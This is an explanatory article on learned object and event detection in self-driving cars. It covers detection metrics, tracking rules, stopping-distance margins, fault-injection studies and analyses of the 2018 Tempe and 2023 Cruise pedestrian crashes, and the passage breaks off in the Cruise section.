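# Object and event detection in self-driving cars: closed-loop safety requirements for a learned detector

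## What the detector does in a self-driving car

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software does all the driving, at least on some roads and in some weather. Object and event detection is the part of driving that involves recognising what a driver has to respond to, such as people, vehicles, debris, a closed ramp or a collision ahead. In most self-driving cars, a machine-learned component called the detector does this by turning data from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects or events. Another program, the planner, uses that list to choose the car's path and speed. An error in the list affects people on the road only through its effect on how the car drives.

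### From the sensors to the brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 m ahead. The car will reach her in just under three seconds.

The sensors first record the pedestrian as pixels and points, which have not yet been identified as a person. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes two test cars, each with six cameras that take 12 images a second, five radars, and a spinning lidar, which measures distances with laser beams and sweeps the full circle 20 times a second. *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2022) compares the strengths of these sensors. Camera images are good for telling what an object is, but distances estimated from them tend to have large errors. Lidar measures three-dimensional shape directly, though a distant object returns only a few points. Radar has a long range, works in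 bad weather and measures speed.

For each object it detects, the detector outputs a box: the coordinates of the centre, the length, width and height, the heading, and a class such as "pedestrian" or "car". Each box has a confidence score, and the software discards boxes that score too low. *Perception component reference implementation design* describes the detectors in Autoware, an open-source driving system. The default lidar detector covers a square reaching 76.8 m from the car in each direction and uses a score threshold of 0.35, so the software would discard a pedestrian's box that scored 0.34.

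The tracker then matches boxes from one frame to the next, gives each object an identity and estimates its velocity. Autoware's tracker publishes results ten times a second, so the car in the example moves about 1.4 m between updates. The tracker can also keep tracking an object for a short time when one detector fails to report it. A prediction module then extends each track into the future, and the pedestrian's likely path crosses the car's lane. The planner uses that path to work out that the car and pedestrian would arrive at the same place, and plans a stop short of it. Control software converts the planned speed into brake pressure.

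The planner in this arrangement receives only the output of perception, not the camera image. In Autoware, that output includes the object list and some cruder data, such as the lidar points that do not belong to the ground, so a pedestrian missing from the list may still appear as an unnamed obstacle. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) divides the uncertainties in the list into existence, state and classification. For example, the pedestrian may be missing, listed with too low a speed, or listed as a cyclist, and any of these errors could change the plan.

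Not every car has these separate stages. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes "pure end-to-end" designs, in which one neural network turns raw pixels into steering commands.

### Detecting is separate from responding

Engineers take most of their vocabulary here from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard also known as J3016, which defines six levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. At Levels 3 to 5, the system performs the entire driving task while it is engaged. Part of that task is "object and event detection and response" (OEDR), which SAE International divides into two subtasks. The first is monitoring the driving environment, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, and preparing to respond, "excluding actual response". The second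 is carrying out the response.

Detection succeeds if the pedestrian is on the detector's list with about the right position and velocity, and response succeeds if the car slows in time. Either can happen without the other. The planner may receive a perfect list and brake too late, or the detector may miss the pedestrian completely and the car may still stop because the vehicle in front has stopped.

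Events are harder than objects to represent with a bounding box. For example, when a stopped school bus extends its stop arm, other drivers in the United States must generally stop, but the bus's position, size, heading and class don't change. A detector can report all of these correctly and still miss the event, and a planner that receives only "stationary bus" may plan a path around it. The correct response also involves more than braking once, because the car has to remain stopped until the arm folds back.

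In the engineering sense, a detector's job is finished once it has reported an object or event. SAE International's monitoring subtask also includes some preparation of the response.

How good detection has to be depends on where the car drives. A system's operational design domain, as SAE International calls it, is the set of conditions the system was designed for, which can include roads, traffic, weather and time of day. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Another is a system for freeways with low-speed traffic, fair weather and good lane markings. A detector that is adequate for one could be inadequate for the other. A car may also need detection to stay inside its domain. For example, a car that must not drive in fog needs some way of recognising fog.

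### How engineers score a detector

The usual way to measure a detector is to run it on recorded data in which people have marked every object, then compare its boxes with theirs. A miss, or false negative, is a real object that the detector does not report. A false detection, or false positive, is a reported object that is not there. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports.

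Suppose a recording contains 50 marked pedestrians and the detector reports 48, of which 40 match a real one. There are 8 false detections and 10 misses, so precision is 40/48, or 83%, and recall is 40/50, or 80%. Raising the score threshold until only 30 detections remain, 29 of them correct, increases precision to 97% but lowers recall to 58%. The detector itself is the same, but the new threshold gives 7 fewer false detections and 11 more misses. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the car does when each kind of error occurs.

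Counting matches requires a rule for when two boxes are close enough. The older rule uses overlap, or "intersection over union", which is the volume (or, seen from above, the area) that the two boxes share, divided by the total they cover together. KITTI, an early benchmark recorded in Karlsruhe, requires an overlap of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians. The same position error reduces the overlap more for small objects. If the reported box for a car 4.5 m long is 0.6 m too far forward, the overlap is still 0.76, so it counts as a match. The same error for a pedestrian with a footprint 0.6 m across leaves no overlap, so the pedestrian counts as a miss and the box as a false detection. Caesar and colleagues therefore match boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground, and repeat the matching with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m.

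Average precision does not depend on a single score threshold. The evaluator lowers the threshold step by step, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve. nuScenes, the public dataset that Caesar and colleagues recorded in Boston and Singapore, uses ten object classes and four distance limits, which gives forty areas. The mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of these areas.

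A high mAP does not guarantee that a matched box has the right size or speed. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) therefore adds five average errors, for position, size, heading, velocity and "attributes" (whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing, for example):

NDS = [5 × mAP + the sum, over the five errors, of (1 − min(1, error))] ÷ 10

Half of the score thus depends on finding objects and half on describing them. In 2019, Caesar and colleagues compared PointPillars, which used lidar, with MonoDIS, which used camera images. Newer detectors have long since overtaken both. Their mAP was nearly equal, at 30.5% for PointPillars and 30.4% for MonoDIS, but their NDS was 45.3% and 38.4%. Much of the gap came from velocity, where the average error was 0.32 m/s for PointPillars and 1.55 m/s for MonoDIS. Because the formula caps each error at 1, MonoDIS received no credit for velocity, the same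 as if its error had been 10 m/s.

PointPillars and MonoDIS also perform very differently on individual classes, despite their equal mAP. PointPillars had an average precision of 59.7% on pedestrians, against 37.0% for MonoDIS, but only 1.1% on bicycles, against 24.5%. This difference should matter to anyone choosing a detector for a city with many cyclists.

The protocol is still in use. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) applies it to 6,019 labelled moments of driving and reports that the evaluation excludes any marked object that returned no lidar or radar signal. Missing a pedestrian wholly hidden from those sensors therefore does not lower the detector's score. NDS also does not measure whether the detector recognises an event like the stop arm.

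The score also doesn't depend on when misses occur. Ten misses scattered over a minute give the same recall as ten in a row, although a tracker can bridge scattered misses but probably not consecutive ones. Caesar and colleagues measure the longest gap in each track, but in a separate tracking test. Average precision also gives little weight to distance. Mao and colleagues point out that missing an object near the car may lower the score about as much as missing one far away.

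### Why there is no written specification of "pedestrian"

With conventional software, an engineer can write a specification of what a component must do and check the code against it. Nobody has managed to write such a specification for a detector, because a definition of "pedestrian" in pixels would have to cover a child, a man carrying a mattress and a woman bent over a pushchair, in every light and from every side. Instead, people draw boxes around thousands of pedestrians, and a training procedure adjusts the network until its output resembles theirs. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the specification for each learning component as "a set of training examples".

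A training set is always an incomplete specification, because no one can collect every possible combination of image and lidar scan. For inputs that fall between the training examples, engineers rely on the network to respond much as it does to the examples nearby, so that a pedestrian who resembles two training pedestrians is treated like them. This approach fits poorly with ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, which is based on the implicit assumption that engineers can specify all functionality. According to the literature that Hoss and colleagues review, perception can't be fully specified except by defining a training set.

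The National Academies committee instead recommends specifying the amount of training data and the dimensions along which it must vary (finding 3-4). For pedestrians, these might include distance, lighting, clothing, posture and how much of the body is in view. An assessor could check a dataset against such a specification, but it constrains only the training data and gives no assurance about what the detector will report on a rainy evening.

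A learned detector will always make some errors. In finding 3-1, the committee attributes "significant error rates" to incomplete sensing and the statistical nature of learned components. However well it is trained, a detector cannot see a pedestrian who is entirely behind a van. Statistical errors arise because the training data may have gaps and learning favours common cases over rare ones. The network may also learn to rely on an accidental cue, as one system for telling bears from dogs did with snow in the background. People also make mistakes when they draw the boxes that label objects in the training data.

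More data usually improves a component's accuracy but costs more, so the National Academies committee treats the accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of data, the resulting error rate, and the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the design. A usable requirement therefore cannot simply be "no misses". It has to state which errors the rest of the car can tolerate, how often, and in what conditions, and the detector's test scores do not contain that information.

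### The two loops

In the driving loop, detections change the car's motion, and the motion changes what the detector receives next. When the car brakes, for example, its position and speed change, so the sensors record a different scene. The National Academies committee gives a case in which the loop helps. The vision system cannot identify an object 100 m ahead, so the car slows down and moves closer, and recognition may then succeed. The loop can also do harm. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the car may keep its speed and have less room left when the detector finally detects her.

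The company that operates the cars runs a second, much slower loop. In this operational loop, experience from deployed cars changes the detector, its targets or the conditions in which the cars may drive. Waymo describes a "data flywheel" in which automated tools and rider feedback identify driving that needs improvement. The company then labels the relevant data, retrains its models and checks them in simulation before they pass through its safety framework. The National Academies committee considers some outer loop of this kind necessary wherever cars will encounter new kinds of object.

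An open-loop test runs the system on recorded data, so its output does not affect what follows. All the scores above come from open-loop tests. If the detector misses the pedestrian in one frame, the next frame is still exactly what the sensors recorded while another driver was steering the car. Waymo compares open-loop simulation to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but does not react to the car. Open-loop tests let engineers run many detectors on identical sensor data from real streets, and simulators do not easily reproduce how real sensors behave. In a closed-loop test, which may take place in simulation, on a track or on a road, the system's output determines what it encounters next. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the car brakes late and gets closer to them, which changes the next frame and can lead to a collision.

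People use "closed-loop" for both the loop that runs many times a second and the one that takes weeks or months, and a closed-loop requirement on the detector covers both. "Recall of at least 90% on pedestrians in this test set" is an open-loop requirement because it would be the same for a delivery robot and a truck. The figure in a closed-loop requirement comes from how misses and false detections affect the driving of a particular vehicle in a particular operational design domain. The operator must also monitor the detector in use and revise the figure, the detector or the domain when experience on the road shows that the derivation was wrong.

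## How a detection error reaches the brakes

A detection error matters when it changes whether the planner treats the road ahead as safe. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) sorts errors by whether they make the road look safer or more dangerous than it is. Missing an object, or reporting a vehicle ahead as farther away or faster than it really is, makes the road look safer, so the car may fail to brake. Detecting an object that isn't there, or reporting a vehicle as too near or too slow, makes the road look more dangerous, so the car may brake unnecessarily.

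Many errors in both groups don't affect the plan. A false detection in the next lane or a missed car that is pulling away may leave it unchanged. An error is decision-relevant if it changes what the planner does. Whether it does depends partly on the tracker and the prediction module, which can shrink or amplify the error before it reaches the planner.

### Short misses and slow starts

*3D Multi-Object Tracking* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple tracker. In each frame, it moves every track forward at its last estimated velocity and matches the detector's new boxes to the predicted positions. If a box matches, the tracker sets the track to a weighted average of the prediction and the box, with more weight on whichever is less uncertain. This method is called a Kalman filter. If no box matches, the tracker continues the track on the prediction alone for two more frames (0.2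 s at ten frames a second) and then deletes it.

A short miss is almost harmless under this rule because the planner still receives an unbroken track. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers 30 cm in two frames, and assuming she kept walking gives a position accurate enough for braking.

Short gaps in detection also have little effect on prediction. In *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025) dropped frames from the input of Trajectron++, a widely used prediction model, in the pattern a slow detector would produce. They never dropped more than two frames in a row. In the worst case, the predicted paths moved by 0.24 m on average, and their end points by 0.34 m. The effect might be larger in busier traffic, since only 18.5% of the cars in the recordings were moving.

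Tracking helps much less with new objects. A box that matches no existing track could be a pedestrian who has just come into view or a false detection, and one frame isn't enough to tell which. Weng and colleagues' tracker therefore creates a track only after the detector has reported the object in three consecutive frames. In their tests on KITTI recordings of cars, requiring three frames instead of one cut false positives from 797 to 365 and raised misses from 693 to 788. Requiring five frames cut false positives only to 278 and raised misses to 988.

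Weng and colleagues chose three frames because that setting gave the best overall score, but the score counts a miss and a false positive equally and ignores where they occur. The misses that a confirmation rule adds all fall at the start of a track, which is when the car most needs information about a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.

A tracker's first position estimates for a new object are its worst. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes an opponent's car that came into view 52 m ahead when the racing car pulled out to overtake. The tracking error was largest at that moment, at 0.29 m along the racetrack and 0.83 m across it. This caused no trouble in the race, but on a street an error of 0.83 m can be enough to misjudge whether a pedestrian is on the kerb or in the lane.

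### How many frames the car can afford to lose

The effect of a late detection depends on how much time the car has to spare. The pedestrian from the previous section comes into view 40 m ahead in the car's path. Suppose the detector runs at ten frames a second and the car brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 s. That delay comes partly from the brakes and partly from the software. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that a robot's components run at different rates, each using the latest output available. A new track may therefore have to wait for the planner's next cycle.

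The distance needed to stop is the speed times the delay, plus the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

stopping distance = v × 0.3 + v² ÷ (2 × 6)

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, the car travels about 4 m during the delay and 16 m while braking, so it needs 20 m to stop. The other 20 m is spare. The car covers it in 1.4 s, during which the detector processes 14 frames. If the tracker needs four frames to confirm a new object, the detector can miss the pedestrian in the first ten and the car will still stop in time, though only just.

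At 60 km/h the car needs 28 m, and the remaining 12 m lasts 0.7 s. That gives 7 frames, or 3 after confirmation.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance to spare | Frames to spare | Frames left after four to confirm | If the detector misses the first eight frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 20.2 m | 19.8 m | 14 | 10 | The car stops 3 m short |
| 60 km/h | 28.1 m | 11.9 m | 7 | 3 | The car hits her at about 36 km/h |
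| 70 km/h | 37.3 m | 2.7 m | 1 | None | The car hits her at about 57 km/h |

The detector has the same recall and average precision in every row, but an extra 10 km/h cuts the number of frames it can miss from ten to three. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, and the car also travels farther during each missed frame. At 70 km/h the car cannot stop in time even if the detector reports the pedestrian in every frame, because confirming the detection takes longer than the time available.

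The road surface matters about as much as speed. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) use stopping distance to test perception. A vision system passes if it recognises a stop sign while the car can still stop comfortably before it. For a driver with a reaction time of 1 s at 30 mph, they calculate stopping distances of 26 m on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.25. On that wet road, the car in the example would need about 44 m to stop from 50 km/h, so it would hit the pedestrian however good the detector was, unless it was travelling more slowly.

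Detection can also be late because the computer is slow. A system that runs at ten frames a second has 100 ms to process each frame, and Pham and colleagues describe frames that take longer as dropped. The planner never receives the boxes from a dropped frame, even if they are correct. In their tests, the detector PointPillars had a median processing time of 88 to 95 ms, close to the limit. Another detector, CenterPoint, was faster but slowed down when they added obstacles to the scene, and its share of dropped frames rose to 16.25%. On a busy street, dropped frames can therefore use up some of the margin just when there are more people to detect.

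Intermittent misses can prevent a tracker from confirming a pedestrian. Suppose the detector reports the pedestrian in three frames, misses her in the fourth, and repeats this pattern. Its recall on her is 75%, but a tracker that requires detections in four consecutive frames never creates a track. A looser rule that accepts any four frames out of five would confirm her at the fifth frame. Once the track exists, the same pattern does no harm, because the tracker bridges every gap. A requirement therefore needs to cover both how many frames the car can safely lose and how likely the detector is to miss that many in a row, which depends on what causes the misses.

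### Long gaps and lost speed

When a detection gap exceeds the tracker's limit, the planner can lose the object for longer than the gap itself. If the tracker can bridge two missed frames and needs four frames to confirm a new object, a two-frame gap doesn't remove the object from the planner's list, but a five-frame gap removes it for about seven frames. The tracker bridges the first two frames of the gap, drops the object for the other three, and then needs four more to confirm it as a new object.

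The new track also lacks the old one's history, including the object's estimated speed. Weng and colleagues' tracker starts every new track at zero velocity relative to the car, so a vehicle that the car is closing on fast will briefly appear to stay at the same distance. A tracker that measures motion relative to the road would instead treat the same vehicle as parked and overestimate the closing speed. The velocity estimate recovers within some frames, but the planner may have to act before then.

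An identity switch occurs when a tracker gives one real vehicle a second identity or confuses two vehicles. *Immortal Tracker* (2021) attributes 99.9% of the CenterPoint tracker's identity switches for vehicles in Waymo's public dataset to tracks that ended too early.

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, measured how such gaps affect braking. They used fault injection, which means inserting known errors into a working system and observing the effects. They simulated a car with lidar, a learned detector, a simple tracker and two rule-based controllers. An emergency braking controller acted when the estimated time to collision fell below 1.2 s, and a cruise controller kept at least 1.8 s behind the vehicle in front. They first ran six kinds of traffic scenario 120 times each without inserted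 errors, and reported no collisions in highway following, stop-and-go traffic, cut-ins or encounters with parked vehicles. They then repeated the scenarios with errors in the detector's output.

In the highway scenario, when the vehicle ahead was deliberately removed from the detector's output for more than 0.4 s, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. Braking began 0.6 s late on average, and a car at 100 km/h travels almost 17 m in that time. The collisions happened after the detector had begun reporting the vehicle correctly again, but the controller treated it as a new object and restarted its estimate of the danger. In stop-and-go traffic, collisions were fewer, but the car came within 1 m of another vehicle in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% without the errors.

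The experiment is better evidence for the mechanism, in which a correct detection arrives too late because the system has discarded the history, than for the size of the effect. The 27.3% is not an estimate of the crash rate for real cars, because the researchers chose how long the vehicle disappeared and did not measure how often a detector loses a vehicle for 0.4 s. They do not name the simulator, and the car had no camera or radar that might have detected the missing vehicle. The two controllers used simple fixed rules, whereas a full planner might have kept some record of the vehicle. The paper also does not report how long the tracker keeps an unmatched track, which probably determines the 0.4 s threshold. Some of the baseline figures are hard to reconcile, since emergency braking occurred in 6.1% of the runs even though the shortest time to collision was 1.6 s, above the 1.2 s trigger.

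Pham and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Autoware, with a different outcome. At first, a simulated car took 30 s to drive 60 m and change lanes. When they added four vehicles to the adjacent lane, the detector remained as accurate but became slower, and the share of frames that took longer than 100 ms rose from 13.8% to 23%. The tracker deleted an object if it received no detection of it for more than a second. When the object was detected again, it had no past positions, so the prediction module produced a poor path for it, and the planner had to replan each time the detected position disagreed with that path. The car stopped and never changed lanes, although there was room. This was a single type of demonstration in a simulator with few scenarios, but a test of detection accuracy alone could not have found the problem.

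Keeping tracks for longer can reduce misses, but it also creates more ghost tracks, which are tracks of objects that have left or never existed. When Weng and colleagues kept unmatched tracks for three frames instead of two, misses fell by 13 and false positives rose by 138. *Immortal Tracker* keeps tracks the longest, continuing to predict the path of an object that has disappeared so that the object can rejoin its old track.

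Some trackers use finer rules than a fixed count. *RobMOT* (2024) proposes deleting a track when the uncertainty in its position exceeds 4 m, because this uncertainty tends to grow faster for ghosts than for real objects that are hidden. But an object whose position is uncertain by 4 m could be in the next lane, so the planner can do little with the track except drive more carefully. *Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* (2024) describes a tracker that lets a low-scoring box keep an existing track alive but not start a new one. This seems sensible, because a low-scoring box is much more likely to be a pedestrian if the detector reported a pedestrian there a moment ago.

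A flickering detection can disturb braking even when no gap is long enough to end a track. When Ganiuly and colleagues made a detection alternate between present and absent in consecutive frames, the car repeatedly switched between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs, and in 61.2% of runs where another vehicle cut in.

### Wrong class, position or speed

A detector may also report an object at the right moment but describe it wrongly. The tracker averages out much of the error if it varies from frame to frame. It does not remove an error that stays the same, such as a distance that is always too long.

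A wrong class mainly affects the prediction module, which uses the class to predict how an object will move. It has little effect on a planner that only has to stop short of an obstacle. If the detector reports a pedestrian as a cyclist, the predicted path may be too fast and too straight. If it reports the pedestrian as a fixed object such as a post, the module may predict no movement, and the planner may pass close by as the pedestrian steps out. Many trackers also match boxes only within a class. When the reported class changes, they start a new track and lose the speed estimate, as happened before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

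The direction of a position error matters more than its size. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) points out that a car that places an obstacle too near tends to stop safely in front of it, while one that places it too far away may hit it. In tests by Ganiuly and colleagues, highway braking began 0.5 s late on average when the reported distance was 20% too long. When the reported distance was too short, emergency braking became 46.2% more frequent, and the average speed in stop-and-go traffic fell by 8.1%.

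Oboril and colleagues give an exact condition for a car that follows another. A position error is relevant to safety if

perceived distance > required safe distance > real distance

Suppose the required distance is 50 m and the real distance is 45 m. If the detector reports 48 m, the planner still slows the car, so the 3 m error has no effect. If it reports 52 m, an error of 7 m, the car keeps its speed. The same 7 m error would be harmless at a real distance of 80 m. A complete miss can be treated the same way, as a perceived distance of infinity.

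Errors in speed grow in the prediction module because it multiplies speed by the prediction time. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb starts to cross at 1.5 m/s and the list gives her speed as 0.5 m/s. After two seconds she will be 3 m into the road, but the prediction places her 1 m from the kerb, where the car might pass her without braking. The error in her predicted position has grown to 2 m, whereas an initial position error of 1 m would have stayed at 1 m. The camera-based detector in the nuScenes comparison had an average velocity error of about an adult's walking speed. A tracker can correct the speed by measuring how far an object moves between frames, but only after following it for a while, so speed is least reliable for objects that have just appeared.

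According to *HiMAP* (2026), nearly all prediction models assume reliable tracks, although most published trackers score below 72% on IDF1, a measure of how consistently a tracker keeps each object's identity. An earlier comparison, *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), tested prediction with and without tracks and concluded that tracks can improve it considerably, but only with careful handling. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (2026) gives the prediction model an estimate of how uncertain each past position is, so that a less certain track produces a wider range of possible paths. It doesn't attempt to handle missing positions or recover from identity switches, the errors that caused the problems in the experiments with long gaps.

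### Braking for nothing

A false detection follows the same route. If it lasts a single frame, the tracker never confirms it. If it lasts long enough to become a track, the prediction module predicts a path for it as it would for a real object, and the planner may brake hard on an empty road. The car made an emergency stop in 41.8% of the highway runs where Ganiuly and colleagues inserted a false obstacle. In most of these stops, the obstacle had lasted less than 0.3 s.

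Braking for a false detection mainly endangers the people behind and the car's own passengers. Researchers disagree about how serious the danger is. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the result of a false detection close ahead as "unnecessary braking, not real danger", whereas a miss means the car must brake harder once it detects the object. Oboril and colleagues quantify the risk for two cars on a motorway at 130 km/h when the front car brakes at 8 m/s² for an obstacle that isn't there. A one-second false alarm can cause a collision with severe injuries only if the second car is less than 20 m behind, a gap of about half a second. They found such short gaps rare enough in recordings of German motorways to leave false detections out of their main calculation.

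That supports treating a single false detection as less dangerous than a single miss of something in the car's path. False detections still matter, though, because they may be far more frequent, and the figure of 20 m is for a brief alarm and a following car that can brake well. A longer alarm, a wet road or a heavy lorry behind would increase the danger. In the simulation by Ganiuly and colleagues, the time gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 s after 38.7% of the needless stops.

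False detections also create an indirect hazard through the measures engineers take against them. Passengers notice every needless stop and complain, while a miss with no consequences usually passes unnoticed, so complaints probably push engineers towards suppressing alarms. They can raise the score threshold, require more frames for confirmation, or hold back hard braking until the danger has persisted for some time. These measures all reduce needless stops, but they also delay or remove some real detections.

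Ganiuly and colleagues tested a rule that allowed emergency braking only after an obstacle had been present for three consecutive frames. Needless emergency stops fell by 63.7%. They don't report separately how the rule affected collisions with real vehicles, but the 40 m example shows how the delay could cause one. If the three frames start only after the tracker has taken four to confirm the pedestrian, the car at 50 km/h still has seven frames to spare. At 60 km/h it has none, so the car hits her if the detector misses her even once before she is confirmed.

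A car can also compensate for doubtful detections by slowing down. In a simulation by Ganiuly and colleagues, slowing down whenever detections became unstable reduced collisions with the vanishing vehicle from 27.3% to 9.4% of runs and made journeys take 6.8% longer. In the 40 m example, driving at 50 km/h instead of 60 km/h allows seven more frames, the same number that confirmation and the persistence rule take together.

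## Three crashes traced from detection to decision

Crashes show which errors occur on real roads and how the rest of the car responds to them, whereas researchers chose the errors in the simulations above. In each of the three crashes below, a self-driving car struck a pedestrian it had already detected, although the evidence of prompt detection in the Santa Monica crash is the operator's own account.

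### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test SUV driven by software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. One human operator was at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

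The radar first detected the woman 5.6 s before impact, when the car was more than 100 m away. The software tracked her continuously from then on, but its label for her and its prediction of her path kept changing.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
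| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

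Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a "goal" that depended on its label. The goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was to drive along the lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored its past positions. The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the software did not predict that she would enter the car's path until 1.2 s before impact.

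The label needed to be correct as well as steady. Between 2.5 and 1.5 s before impact, the label stayed at "bicycle" and the software could use her past positions, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. A steady "pedestrian" label might have saved her, because the software could use a pedestrian's measured velocity to predict a crossing outside a crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the software never gave her that label because she was outside a crosswalk and its design did not account for jaywalking.

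A more accurate detector could therefore have prevented this crash, but one with a higher overall score would not necessarily have done so. The whole episode lasts 56 frames at ten frames a second. If most pedestrians in a test set are on pavements and crosswalks, a detector could mislabel every jaywalker and lose very little average precision.

The car's braking limits determined how long the software had to make a correct prediction. The software allowed a deceleration of at most 7 m/s² and let it build up by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so full braking took 1.4 s to develop. Under those limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop from 44.6 mph. The positions and speeds in the NTSB's data place the car 42 m from the point of impact about 2.3 s before the collision. A correct prediction within 3.3 s of the first detection would therefore have let the car stop within its normal limits.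 When the software detected the danger, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact.

The planner then delayed braking for most of the remaining time. If avoiding a collision required braking beyond the limits, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over, but it did not alert her when that second began. If braking within the limits still could not prevent the collision when the second ended, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. The car had slowed by a few miles per hour by then, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn, and it hit the woman at 39 mph.

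Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because it worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. The persistence rule that Ganiuly and colleagues tested involves the same trade-off. Uber had some reason to worry about sudden braking, since in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these collisions followed needless braking.

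Hard braking would still have helped 1.2 s before impact. Police found that the SUV could decelerate at about 9 m/s² on that road. With a delay of 0.3 s before the brakes acted, it would have hit the woman at about 19 mph, half the actual speed. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking system, which Uber's software switched off whenever it was driving. In 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, the simulated car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. However, Volvo assumed ideal sensors, and the result is hard to reconcile with the system's stated limits, which included a maximum speed reduction of 28 mph for pedestrians.

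The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber's design also relied on the operator to brake in emergencies when its software withheld hard braking.

To catch these faults, a requirement would have to cover prediction and braking as well as detection. It could be that whenever an object's measured motion is taking it into the car's path, the software must recognise the conflict while the car can still stop normally, whatever the object's label. Engineers could check this with simulated pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks while their labels change. The requirement would also have to include hard braking when a collision has become unavoidable.

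After the crash, Uber changed its software along these lines, so that it kept an object's history when the label changed and braked as hard as its limits allowed to reduce the severity of an impact. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have begun controlled braking more than 4 s before impact (Fortune, 2019). The car was then at least 76 m away, nearly twice the distance it needed, so it plausibly would have avoided the pedestrian, although the claim is Uber's own.

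### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Smart Cities Dive reported that the Cruise car struck her at 18.6 mph. The car stopped, then moved again with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet (6 m), according to Luu's notes on the official review. She survived with serious injuries.

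Cruise commissioned that review from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes. Stanford CIS (2024) points out that the published version of Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted and that the firm is known for working with defendants. Outsiders therefore can't check Exponent's findings as closely as they can check the NTSB's account of Tempe.

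Exponent found that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked the woman before the other vehicle hit her, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Carrier Management (2024) lists three later faults that led to the dragging: the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and had its own position wrong. Davina News' *GM Cruise probe finds poor leadership at center of accident response* quotes Exponent's conclusion that the software had classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over towards the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

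The misclassified collision is an error of event detection. The software had to decide what kind of collision had just happened in order to choose a manoeuvre. Pulling over is reasonable after a scrape along the side, since a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, but if a person is underneath, pulling over can drag them along the road. The misclassification caused harm only because the two kinds of collision led to different manoeuvres.

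A detector with a better score would probably not have prevented the dragging. The usual scores measure boxes around objects and do not account for collisions. A person under the car may also return no lidar or radar signal, in which case the nuScenes evaluation would exclude her.

An accuracy target for the collision classifier would be better, but engineers would struggle to show that the classifier met it. Pedestrians end up under driverless cars so rarely that a company has almost no real examples to test on, and simulated collisions may not reproduce what the sensors record in real ones.

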